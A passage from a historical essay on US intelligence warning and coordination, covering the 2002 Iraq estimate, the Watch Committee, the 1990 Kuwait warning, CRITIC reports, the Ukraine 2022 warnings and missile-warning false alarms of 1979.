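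The State Department's drone analyst also agreed with the Air Force. When the committee's staff asked why he had not joined the footnote, he said that this was probably an example of the speed of the process, and that the Air Force had already put the point on record. Readers of the October estimate therefore saw only the Air Force dissenting, although analysts at two other agencies shared its view. In another estimate the following month, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army joined the Air Force's dissent. Joining a footnote takes little work, but agencies first need time to find out that they agree.

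The CIA's chemical weapons analyst said she had mainly wanted time to reread the draft after every agency had made its changes. Analysts could do this with the second draft, but they had only five days, including a weekend, before the board met. The State Department's dissent on uranium shows how easily they could miss a mistake in that time. The department had written that claims of Iraqi attempts to obtain uranium in Africa were "highly dubious." While formatting the estimate, the council's staff moved a dispute over Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes into an annex. They split up the State Department's text in the process and accidentally put the uranium sentence in the annex too. State's analysts edited their text again on 30 September without noticing. In the printed estimate, their warning appeared about sixty pages from the claim it disputed. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed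 the mistake partly on speed.

The uranium claim was too strong. The drafters wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, which is concentrated ore. A CIA nuclear analyst told the committee that he wished the agencies had added a caveat, and that the pace was part of the reason they missed it. But the wording did not come from the rush. The council's staff had taken the nuclear discussion largely from an August CIA paper and a September Defense Intelligence Agency paper, and the second contained almost the same phrase. Several analysts did not remember discussing uranium at the meeting, where they spent most of their time on other nuclear evidence. The State Department's analyst objected to the claim, and the officer in charge then kept it out of the key judgments.

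Doubts about the claim surfaced quickly. On 2 October, the day after the board approved the estimate, Tenet's deputy told the committee that the CIA did not find the African reports very credible. That weekend the agency persuaded the White House to remove a similar claim from a presidential speech. Another week of review might have brought these doubts into the estimate. But the committee also found that the CIA's position was inconsistent and that the agency kept approving similar language for months.

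Iraq had tried to buy mapping software for its drones that covered only the United States, and the draft estimate described this as "strongly" suggesting an interest in American targets. A CIA analyst proposed deleting "strongly" because newer information raised the possibility that the buyer had not known what he was ordering. The officer in charge received the proposal on the day the estimate was approved, after returning from the board meeting. Tenet and his deputy kept the approved wording because they thought a line about continuing efforts to learn more was enough. A longer schedule would have fixed this only if the CIA had shared the new information. It did not send the other agencies a report until 18 November.

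One Energy Department analyst said that the usual months of meetings, with "a little bit of blood on the floor," had not taken place and that much good scientific debate was lost. Another analyst there thought the result was fair because the estimate included the department's position on the tubes.

### Whether haste caused the error

The testimony shows that the short schedule made the estimate worse, but not that it caused the main errors. In Conclusion 89, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that more time might have let the analysts correct "some minor inaccuracies," but that none of the fundamental analytical flaws resulted from the limited time. Most of the analysts agreed. Even the chemical weapons analyst who wanted to reread the draft said her agency would not have changed any of its main judgments.

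One reason is that much of the text was old. Reusing language that the agencies have already coordinated lets drafters avoid repeating arguments, and the estimate's drafters probably could not have covered every weapons program in three weeks without it. But reuse also carries over old mistakes that the agencies have already approved. A CIA analyst of delivery systems said that his group could not argue with the text because the group had written the same things in earlier publications. Some reused passages had been reviewed less than others, since much of the nuclear discussion came from single-agency papers.

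Reuse can also hide uncertainty. The committee used the word "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The estimate's claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and might have stocked as much as 500 metric tons rested largely on a judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck could indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three such steps had a 70 percent chance of being right if the previous one was. The chance that all three were right would be

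0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34.

The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but this chain would give a reader no grounds for treating it as a fact.

The analysts also shared a long-standing assumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before 1991, and American agencies had underestimated them. The committee found that analysts, collectors and managers then presumed that the programs had continued, and attributed the lack of clear evidence to successful concealment. Nobody commissioned a rival analysis to challenge the assumption. In its *Case Study* of Iraq, the presidential commission that reported in 2005 considered the original hypothesis reasonable but found that it had become a presumption, so that analysts in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The commission noted that other major intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had them, and those services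 were not working to the senators' deadline.

The nuclear judgment fits this explanation less well. In joint papers from 1997 onward, the agencies had judged that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear program. The October estimate was the first in which most of them judged that it had, so the slower reviews had not already approved this error. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) raised the possibility of undue politicization and treated the shift as suggestive but not proof. Neither the Senate committee nor the presidential commission found that political pressure had changed the judgments.

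With more time, the agencies might have had to explain why they had changed their minds about the nuclear program. However, they had been arguing about the aluminum tubes, the main new evidence, since the spring of 2001 without settling the matter. The hurried drafting did at least bring the dispute to the attention of Tenet, who told the committee that he had not known about it until then.

The agencies had more than five months between the estimate's release and the invasion in March 2003 to reconsider it, and what they did in that time is a better test than anyone's recollection of whether a longer deadline would have helped. They corrected some details. In January they softened the claim about the mapping software, and in February, after Iraq supplied new data, they reduced the assessed range of one missile from as much as 300 kilometers to about 171. They did not reconsider the main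 assumption. When United Nations inspectors returned in November and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine plant cited in the estimate, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. In the same months, according to *Case Study*, serious doubts arose about a source code-named Curveball, who had supplied nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about those doubts before he presented the American case to the United Nations in February.

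Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the prewar analysis under contract, criticized the schedule more harshly than the Senate committee did. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, they argued that the three-week limit and the use of three drafters for separate sections made it "next to impossible" to apply consistent standards of evidence. This is a more serious charge than poor wording, since a claim about drones and a claim about chemical stocks could reach the key judgments on very different amounts of proof. But they thought the most important weakness was uncritical acceptance of established assumptions, and that re-examining these would probably not have changed such firmly held judgments.

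### How much the lost caveats mattered

The Senate committee's division between minor inaccuracies and fundamental flaws oversimplifies a little. The committee also concluded that the agencies had presented what they thought as what they knew, and it called the failure to explain uncertainty one of the estimate's key failures. Some of the caveats that analysts said they had left out for lack of time would have helped explain that uncertainty. Haste probably did not cause the agencies' wrong answer, but it made them sound surer of it than many of their analysts were, which matters to a member of Congress deciding whether to authorize a war.

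Even so, the caveats that survived did not always reach the public. On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified white paper with the same general conclusions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the white paper left out the classified estimate's opening caveat on chemical stocks, that the agencies had "little specific information." It also dropped phrases such as "we assess," which officials said they removed for style because the paper would represent the whole government. Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction," toward a more dangerous Iraq. The drafters had been working on the white paper since May, so these changes are hard to blame on a lack of time.

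There are reasons to be careful with the testimony. The analysts spoke after the invasion, when it was becoming clear that they had been wrong and blaming the deadline would have been convenient, so their refusal to blame it for their main judgments is fairly credible. But people who have defended a judgment for years may underestimate how much a longer debate could have changed their minds. The committee also had an interest in finding that the deadline did little harm, since its own members had asked for the estimate on short notice. No estimate written more slowly from the same evidence exists for comparison.

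The committee's other conclusion about timing, Conclusion 88, is easier to accept. The committee found that the agencies should have started an estimate on Iraq without waiting for the senators' letters. They had begun the public white paper four months before the classified estimate, so they evidently knew the subject was important. Tenet later agreed that an earlier start would have helped. In the passage quoted by 911plus, he was confident that the agencies would then have shown more clearly what they did and did not know about Iraq's weapons, but he did not say that they would have reached a different conclusion.

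## How have warnings been issued when coordination was too slow?

The 2002 Iraq estimate took about three weeks, and there may not be that much time when an army is already moving toward a border. American agencies gave warning its own channels partly for speed and partly because warning analysts have a different job. The writers of estimates and daily reports concentrate on what is likely, while warning analysts look for signs of an attack that may be improbable but would be disastrous.

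*A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article by the intelligence officer Davis, illustrates the difference between political, military and warning analysts with an imaginary power that threatens a small American ally. The political analyst asks whether the leaders want to distract their own public, and the military analyst counts the units on exercise near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the threat is cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and checks how many submarines have left their usual waters and whether museums are packing up their art.

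### The Watch Committee

Within weeks of the North Korean invasion in June 1950, an interagency committee began meeting weekly to look for signs of the next attack. It soon became known as the Watch Committee and lasted until 1975. Patton described how it worked in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account from about 1959. Its members were senior officers from the main agencies, and the Deputy Director of Central Intelligence chaired it. They reported to the United States Intelligence Board, which consisted of the agency heads and also approved estimates. A staff of 25 at the National Indications Center prepared the material, and one of its officers was on duty at all hours.

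The staff worked from indicator lists. An indicator was a major step that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war, and an indication was evidence that it was taking that step. Analysts sorted the indicators into four stages. Long-range indicators were efforts to build particular military capabilities. Medium-range indicators might accompany a decision to prepare the country for any eventuality. Short-range indicators involved alerting and positioning forces for specific attacks, and the last group would come just before an attack. The costlier and more urgent a step, the more it suggested that Moscow had committed itself to war.

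Other lists gave collectors specific signs to watch for. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice that some subway stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual places. Together, these could point to civil defense preparations. Patton admitted that the lists went out of date quickly and that the staff had produced nothing satisfactory on missiles, which would leave the least time.

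The committee had a fixed weekly routine. From Friday to Monday noon the agencies screened incoming reports, and on Monday afternoon the center sent them a provisional agenda by teletype. Each agency held its own preparatory meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and wrote its conclusions in the meeting. The members checked the wording with their agency heads that afternoon, and the center then sent the conclusions to officials around the world. The agencies did not finish the supporting report until Thursday, and readers received the printed version on Friday.

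Agencies coordinating an estimate usually argue over a long text from which the key judgments are drawn. The Watch Committee agreed on a few sentences of conclusions first and released them about two days before the evidence. This saved time while still requiring the agencies to agree, though readers had to trust the conclusions until the evidence arrived on Friday. Agreement was also easy in most weeks, when the conclusions amounted to a standard statement that no attack was expected soon.

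In an emergency the members could meet at once, and Patton reported that a conclusion had sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the chairman summoned them. He credited their weekly Wednesday meetings, saying they could settle urgent questions quickly because arguing over minor ones had taught them one another's evidence and habits. His explanation is plausible, and it suggests that agencies cannot save time by meeting only in a crisis. But Patton worked in the system, and he gave no figures on how often the hurried conclusions were right.

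Patton thought joint discussion also reduced false alarms. Specialists who spend all their time looking for an attack might see one too often, but they had to persuade colleagues from other agencies before a warning went out. By his account, the system prevented many scares that would otherwise have started when officials outside intelligence saw raw reports.

He acknowledged that indicator lists had limits. They suited a surprise attack, because the preparations would stand out. But when two neighbors were already in a tense dispute, one side might finish preparing for a limited attack before its leaders had decided whether to make it. Analysts could then show that an attack was possible, but beyond that they could do little except look for evidence of the decision.

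Some people proposed a machine that could store weighted indications and give a "temperature" reading with a predicted place and time of danger. Patton and his colleagues hesitated because much of the information was uncertain, and the weights, which would reflect somebody's hurried judgment, even more so. But Patton did not want to rule the idea out forever. More and more warning information came in technical fragments, such as detected radar signals, that people found hard to combine by hand.

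### What a committee does to a warning

Cynthia Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, so her criticism is especially well informed. In October 1950, in the week before American troops first met Chinese forces in Korea, the committee's predecessor recorded that China had, with increasing probability, decided against open intervention. Its members reasoned that China would have intervened earlier if it meant to, since North Korean resistance was collapsing. China had already sent a political warning through the Indian ambassador on 3 October. The agencies were meeting as often as they needed to, but the judgment they agreed on was wrong.

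Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, an introduction for students published in 1987, explained why people under pressure make this kind of error. During a crisis, analysts have no time to go back through weeks of files, so they work from memory and form a general impression. A group seeking consensus faces the same deadline. Its members may help by knowing which source to distrust, but someone who disagrees with recognized experts and his own superiors will be tempted to stay quiet. The chiefs who approve the result have read less of the evidence than the analysts and rely more on what they already believe. Grabo recommended keeping some analysts free of daily reporting to study the indications in depth.

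Grabo also argued in *Strategic Warning*, an earlier article on timing, that evidence often gets worse as an attack approaches. Officials tended to assume that it improves, so that the best warning comes in the last days or hours. But troops and supplies move weeks or months ahead, where others can see them, while the final steps, such as staff conferences and orders to attack, are easy to hide. Commanders also change their dates. In a study of 162 planned attacks that she cited, about 44 percent started late, 5 percent early and 51 percent on schedule. Hitler is said to have put off his attack on Western Europe 29 times. The Dutch had a source in German counterintelligence who told them of nearly every date, and by May 1940 they had stopped believing him.

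If she was right, delivering the last day's reports faster would help less than it seems to. An agency would gain more by deciding early that an attack is probable and telling leaders that it cannot name the day. She blamed the surprise of June 1950 largely on thin intelligence collection in North Korea, which she attributed to officials' disbelief that an attack would come.

Even a correct warning could leave out information leaders needed. According to Davis, the warning staff reported several weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 that Soviet forces were ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary. He offered this as a satisfactory example of strategic warning. It gave leaders good reason to prepare, but left open the harder question of what the Kremlin would decide. Some analysts argued strongly that fear of world opinion would deter it.

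### The officer who could warn alone

After the committee ended in 1975, responsibility for national warning eventually passed to the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, one of the officers who also managed estimates. This officer had a small staff and could write directly to senior officials without holding a meeting or getting the agencies to agree on wording. But readers got one official's opinion and had to work out for themselves how many others shared it.

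Charles Allen of the CIA was the warning officer in the summer of 1990. On 17 July Saddam Hussein publicly attacked the oil policies of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and the first unconfirmed reports of Iraqi troops gathering in the south arrived the same day. On 25 July Allen sent senior officials a "warning of war" memorandum that put the chance of Iraqi military action against Kuwait at about 60 percent. He followed it with a "warning of attack" on 1 August, hours before the invasion. In an interview for *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel 1997), an Air War College research paper, Allen said that the build-up was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's part of a disputed oil field. He said he could not convince the national leadership that Saddam was doing more than trying to frighten Kuwait into paying.

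The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had much the same evidence and published contradictory interpretations of it. *A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum, 1997) laid out the sequence day by day for the agency. Patrick Lang, the agency's senior officer for the Middle East, could write to his superiors directly, as Allen could, while the agency's regular publications went to more readers.

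| Date in 1990 | Direct warnings | Published assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Lang tells his director that the Iraqi activity is "not a rehearsal" | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force, though small incursions are possible |
| 24–25 July | Warning reports describe Iraq's forces as sufficient for its aims | Iraq is unlikely to use force but could occupy all of Kuwait in five days |
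| 27 July | Lang and other analysts tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq will invade | Tensions are subsiding, and Kuwait will probably give Saddam most of what he wants |
| 30–31 July | Lang writes twice that Saddam is not bluffing | Military action is likely if Kuwait stands firm, and Iraq may consider taking what it cannot negotiate |

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff received Lang's first message. By 30 July the published assessments had moved most of the way toward his view, but readers who had followed them for ten days had mostly read that an invasion was unlikely. An official inclined to doubt Lang or Allen could find support in the same agencies' published assessments. Ordinary coordination might have forced the two sides to confront each other, but most specialists expected a bluff or a limited land grab, so Lang and Allen's view might well have ended up as a footnote.

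The agency also had a watch condition, a graded scale of concern that directed collection as well. The regional military command adopted it for Iraq in April at the lowest level, "potential threat". The command and the agency moved to the third level on 21 July and the second on 24 and 25 July. On 1 August they declared a "clear and immediate threat", the first time any command or agency had done so before a conflict began. An Air Force chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive of Gulf War records, lists a separate warning to the administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade.

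Policymakers responded as if Saddam were bluffing. On 24 July American tanker aircraft went to the United Arab Emirates for an exercise meant to show support. The next day the American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam, who warned that Iraq would respond if humiliated, and on 28 July President George H. W. Bush sent him a conciliatory message. General Norman Schwarzkopf briefed the defense secretary on options for deploying forces on 31 July. On the evening of 1 August the president's advisers were still discussing whether he should telephone Saddam when reports of the attack came in.

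US policymakers had relied mainly on Arab leaders who knew Saddam. As late as 31 July, King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt assured them that Saddam was only blustering. Israel's intelligence service had judged that his earlier threats were meant to deter an Israeli strike. Kuwait partly stood down its forces on 26 July. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests" would have predicted a full-scale invasion.

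Mitzel thought this inexcusable. He argued that Iraqi speeches and newspapers alone should have made the invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. Iraq had publicly accused Kuwait of military aggression and of stealing its oil, and Saddam had described economic pressure as a kind of war in an earlier speech to Arab leaders. But Mitzel selected these passages knowing what had happened, and Saddam had also threatened in April to burn half of Israel if it attacked him. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches had not been a defining part of his own analysis, which rested on images of the troops, their numbers and their positions. A stronger argument is Grabo's general rule, written three years earlier, that a sudden build-up far beyond any defensive need usually means a government intends to use force or expects to have to.

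The invasion came sixteen days after the first reports and eight days after Allen's memorandum. A warning committee of the 1950s could have met several times in that period, and there might even have been time to write a short estimate. The problem was that the evidence showed what Iraq could do, but leaders and warning officers disagreed about what it would do. Patton had expected indicator lists to fail on that second question.

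Even if Bush had believed Allen, he might not have been able to prevent the attack. Saudi Arabia agreed to receive American ground forces only on 6 August, after Iraq had taken Kuwait. But he had more than a week in which he could have explicitly threatened war. Britain had sent troops to Kuwait in 1961 when Iraq threatened the country, and no invasion followed.

### The 1992 diagnosis and the end of the post

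Less than two years later, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) asked a small panel whether the warning arrangements made sense. The panel heard 47 expert witnesses and presented its findings in the DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992). It believed that every major warning failure of the previous fifty years came from a failure to put scattered reports together and draw a conclusion, and that none came simply from a lack of information. That is too sweeping, given Grabo's account of the thin collection in North Korea, but it fits Kuwait well.

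The panel thought the agencies' professional culture worked against warning because it put "a premium on consensus" and discouraged analysts from considering unthinkable explanations of ambiguous evidence. The panel looked for a special analytical technique used by warning specialists and found none. The specialists reasoned from the same data in the same way as everyone else, but were more likely to spot threats because they were looking for them.

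The panel also called the national warning system "more of an illusion than a reality." The military had a worldwide network with common standards, but the civilian agencies mostly treated warning as a by-product of daily reporting. Nobody below the Director was clearly accountable for warning. The panel considered the warning officer's post a useful step but in some ways a token one, because the officer had little staff and the agencies could treat having him as a substitute for having a system. Readers in the White House, the Pentagon and Congress nevertheless praised his work as often ahead of emerging threats.

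The task force wanted to make the warning officer a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, with dedicated warning units in every major agency, regular meetings with the regional officers, and a document after each meeting. He could also have added his own judgment when he thought the agencies' joint product was incomplete or misleading, so that readers would see the common view and his objection together. This would have addressed the main weakness of Allen's memorandum, which reached leaders separately from the assessments it contradicted.

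The post never gained that standing. When the Center for Strategic Intelligence Research published Grabo's longer book *Anticipating Surprise* in 2002, the foreword lamented that few of the Cold War's warning experts were still in the intelligence agencies. In 2011 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence abolished the warning officer's position and left warning to the officers for each region and subject.

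There is a case for that decision, since a regional specialist knows the country better and a person whose whole job is to sound alarms may lose his readers' attention. Patton had considered the same choice half a century earlier. One option was to train all analysts to think about warning, which he compared to a highway safety campaign or a campaign against sin. He preferred a small group with no other duty. The 1992 panel's finding that people see threats when they are assigned to look for them supports him, as does the experience of 1990, when most of the regional officers did not expect the invasion even though they were the experts.

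### Messages sent before anyone checks them

A CRITIC is an urgent report of an event that may need the president's immediate attention, such as signs of an imminent attack or the sudden collapse of an allied government. The Eisenhower administration created the system in 1958, after agencies found that important intercepts could take hours to reach Washington. The goal was for a message to reach the president within ten minutes of someone recognizing its importance. Missile warnings must move even faster and have a separate system of sensors and procedures.

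Ten minutes is too short for coordination, so officials agreed in advance on the kinds of events that qualify, the format, and the recipients. Authorized collectors, including the listening posts of the National Security Agency (NSA), can then send a CRITIC without asking headquarters or any other agency. The message goes to the White House, the main command centers and the other agencies at the same time. This is an early form of standing approval, though a person still decides to send each message.

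Before sending a CRITIC, the sender checks only that the report is what it appears to be and fits the criteria. After delivery, analysts ask whether the translation is right, whether other sources agree and whether there is an innocent explanation. Follow-up messages can correct or cancel the first. Recipients are supposed to understand that a CRITIC is a report, not an assessment, but a president woken at night may find that distinction hard to keep in mind.

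The clearest example of this risk is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 4 August 1964. Two days earlier, North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer. An American listening post in South Vietnam then intercepted an order for boats to prepare for military operations. The order did not name a target, but the post sent a CRITIC warning of a possible attack on American destroyers that night. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian who later reexamined the intercepts, concluded that the order concerned the salvage of boats damaged in the first clash. The destroyers' crews, already expecting an attack, reported one that almost certainly never took place, and the United States bombed North Vietnam within a day.

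The warning was defensible, since ships that might be under threat should be told quickly and a false alarm does them little harm. The damage came when Washington used the same unchecked reporting to justify retaliation, a decision that could have waited for the intercepts to be retranslated.

### Two warnings with time to spare

In October 1990 the agencies issued an estimate on Yugoslavia through ordinary coordination. They judged that the country would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two, that economic reform would not save it, and that bitter violence between its peoples would follow. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June. The estimate was early, clear and right about the breakup, but it was wrong in one important respect. The agencies considered a full-scale war between the republics unlikely, and Croatia was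 at war within months.

American policy hardly changed. Senior officials were occupied with the crisis over Kuwait and the weakening of the Soviet Union, and two of the most influential, Brent Scowcroft at the White House and Lawrence Eagleburger at the State Department, had served in Belgrade and had their own opinions. In Belgrade in June 1991, four days before Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, Baker was still urging the republics to stay together.

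The agencies had also told readers that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. Officials who then did little may have been following the estimate rather than ignoring it. The estimate contained less on how outsiders might limit the killing after a breakup, which was the decision still open to them. The agencies were not too slow in this case, because the estimate came eight months before the declarations of independence and well over a year before the war in Bosnia.

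When U.S. intelligence agencies warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they had time, they agreed, and leaders were willing to act. Russia had massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021 and withdrawn only some of them. The build-up resumed in the autumn, and in October intelligence chiefs told Biden that satellite images, intercepts and human sources together indicated that Putin was preparing a large invasion. The agencies then had about four months before the invasion, longer than the normal schedule for an estimate.

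Biden spent the first weeks warning other governments. In early November he sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to say that Washington knew of the plans and to set out the consequences of an invasion. Later that month Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors. Many allies doubted her. France and Germany had seen the same troops but thought an invasion would cost Putin too much to make sense, and some officials remembered the American claims about Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Britain shared the American view and supported it publicly.

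The administration responded by releasing more evidence. For each disclosure, officials asked the agencies for a version that could go to allies or the press, and the agency that had collected the intelligence checked whether that version would expose a source. Because each check covered only a few sentences, the checks could keep up with events. In early December officials described a planned force of up to 175,000 troops and released satellite photographs. In January they said that Russia had sent operatives to stage a pretext for war in eastern Ukraine, and in February that it planned to film a faked attack. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February.

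The warning did not deter Putin, but it gave allies time to prepare sanctions and Ukraine's supporters time to send weapons, and it made Russia's pretexts hard to believe. It did not persuade everyone, even among those with the most to lose. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. After the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right and that French intelligence had thought the cost of conquest too high.

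The same agencies wrongly expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's army quickly, and some officials thought Kyiv could fall within days. The State Department's intelligence bureau reportedly gave more weight to opinion polls showing that Ukrainians would fight. The agencies had good sources on Russian plans and months to examine them, but far fewer people seriously tested the assumption that a much smaller army would collapse, even with the extra time.

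## How is a warning checked when there are only minutes?

The agencies had four months to examine Russia's plans for Ukraine. Officers who watch for a missile attack on the United States have less than half an hour, but they still check each warning before it reaches the president. Missile warning is the best documented case of review in so little time, because several false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to official inquiries whose findings are now public.

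### From launch to decision

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, an American satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust about one minute after launch. The satellite immediately sends its data to several command posts, including one that belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that tells both governments whether they are under attack.

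Ground radars cannot detect the missile until it rises above their horizon. The northern radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Radars like these would confirm the satellite's report about halfway through the flight. American missiles also need time to leave their silos, and an article in War on the Rocks put the launch sequence at five minutes or more. A 1975 RAND study that the National Security Archive (2019) released estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

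On those figures, the president would have to decide by about minute 23 to 25. That leaves eight to ten minutes from the radar report for officers to confer, reach the president and explain the options, and for the president to choose. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different decades. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimated that the president would have two to three minutes at best. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood in 1979 that the president would have three to seven.

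Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. The radars of the late 1960s could give only three to seven minutes' warning of them, and a second sensor might confirm the attack too late to be useful.

The deadline exists because the United States wants the option of firing its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, a policy called launch under attack. A president could instead retaliate later with missiles from submarines, which would leave much more time to examine the evidence. Bruce Blair, a critic of the policy, argued that when planners adopted it in the late 1970s, they weakened an older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

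### The checks that fit

The main check compares two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Satellites detect heat, and radars detect radio waves reflected from an object. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, which does not produce the heat of a rocket launch. Sunlight on clouds can look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, but a radar would not track it as a missile. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes another kind of sensor that detects the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion. Its evidence would be hard to doubt, but it would come only after the first weapon had gone off.

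Officers discuss the evidence in a fixed sequence of telephone conferences, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* after an inquiry for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare what they see. If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces begin to protect themselves. A missile attack conference adds the president.

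Between January 1979 and June 1980 the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, about seven a day, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. By the senators' count, the officers moved up to a threat assessment conference only four times. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The routine calls took little effort and gave the officers constant practice, much as weekly meetings did for the Watch Committee.

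A single officer, either the NORAD commander or the director on duty, has to tell the conference whether a launch threatens North America and how confident he is. Under procedures from 1977, an assessment of medium or high confidence led straight to the missile attack conference.

The word "confidence" can mislead. On 3 October 1979 William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined a threat conference at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memorandum that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No other radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed.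 The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. NORAD may have been right that the radar was working, but listeners needed to know whether there was a missile.

Officers follow a script on some of these calls. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined the missile warning rules that U.S. Strategic Command issued in 2011, some of which may since have changed. When short-range missiles are fired at forces abroad, an operator announces the launch in set words and then asks each recipient to acknowledge. The rules allow more false alarms in these cases for the sake of speed, since troops need every minute to take cover, but warnings of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. In peacetime, operators abroad must take two separate actions to release a warning message, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. This may remove the safeguard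 against accidental release when operators are most likely to make a mistake.

Officers and advisers can also ask whether an attack makes sense at that moment. This takes almost no time, because everyone on the call already knows whether there is a crisis. But the check is weak by itself. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, most specialists thought an invasion made no sense for Saddam Hussein. The check can also make a false alarm more believable during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

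### What a second sensor does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change an officer's mind:

odds after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there is none).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a quiet night is 1 in 100,000. The satellites would detect a real attack 99 percent of the time and raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of nights. An alarm is therefore 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990 times as likely when there is an attack as when there isn't. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack are about 990 to 100,000, or a chance of about 1 percent. Even with a very good sensor, most alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

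Suppose the radars detect a real attack 95 percent of the time, give a false report on 0.1 percent of nights, and make mistakes independently of the satellites. A radar report multiplies the odds of an attack by another 950, raising the chance to about 90 percent. If the radars are working and show nothing, the odds fall by a factor of about 20, and the chance drops to roughly 1 in 2,000.

In a crisis, the same readings imply a higher chance of attack. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, the satellite report alone raises it to about 50 percent. If radars then detect nothing, it falls only to about 5 percent, which few officers would be comfortable dismissing.

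The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. If both reports pass through the same computer, half of the false satellite reports might come with a false radar report. The radar report would then multiply the odds of an attack by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. On the quiet night, the chance of an attack would rise from 1 percent to just under 2 percent, even though the officer would see two sensors agree.

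### The test data of November 1979

That kind of shared failure happened on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, found that data from a test scenario had inadvertently entered the computers that processed live warnings. The data came from software for testing the computers, not from a training tape as newspapers reported, and NORAD could not reproduce exactly how the data had reached the live display.

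The simulated attack looked real enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize it as false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how the alarm was stopped, in a memorandum that accompanied Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing. Within 60 seconds they saw that this data contradicted the warning, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

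The alarm still nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Odom called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though Carter was not aboard.

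Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered them to a higher alert. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) describes a full alert. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

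### The faulty chip of June 1980

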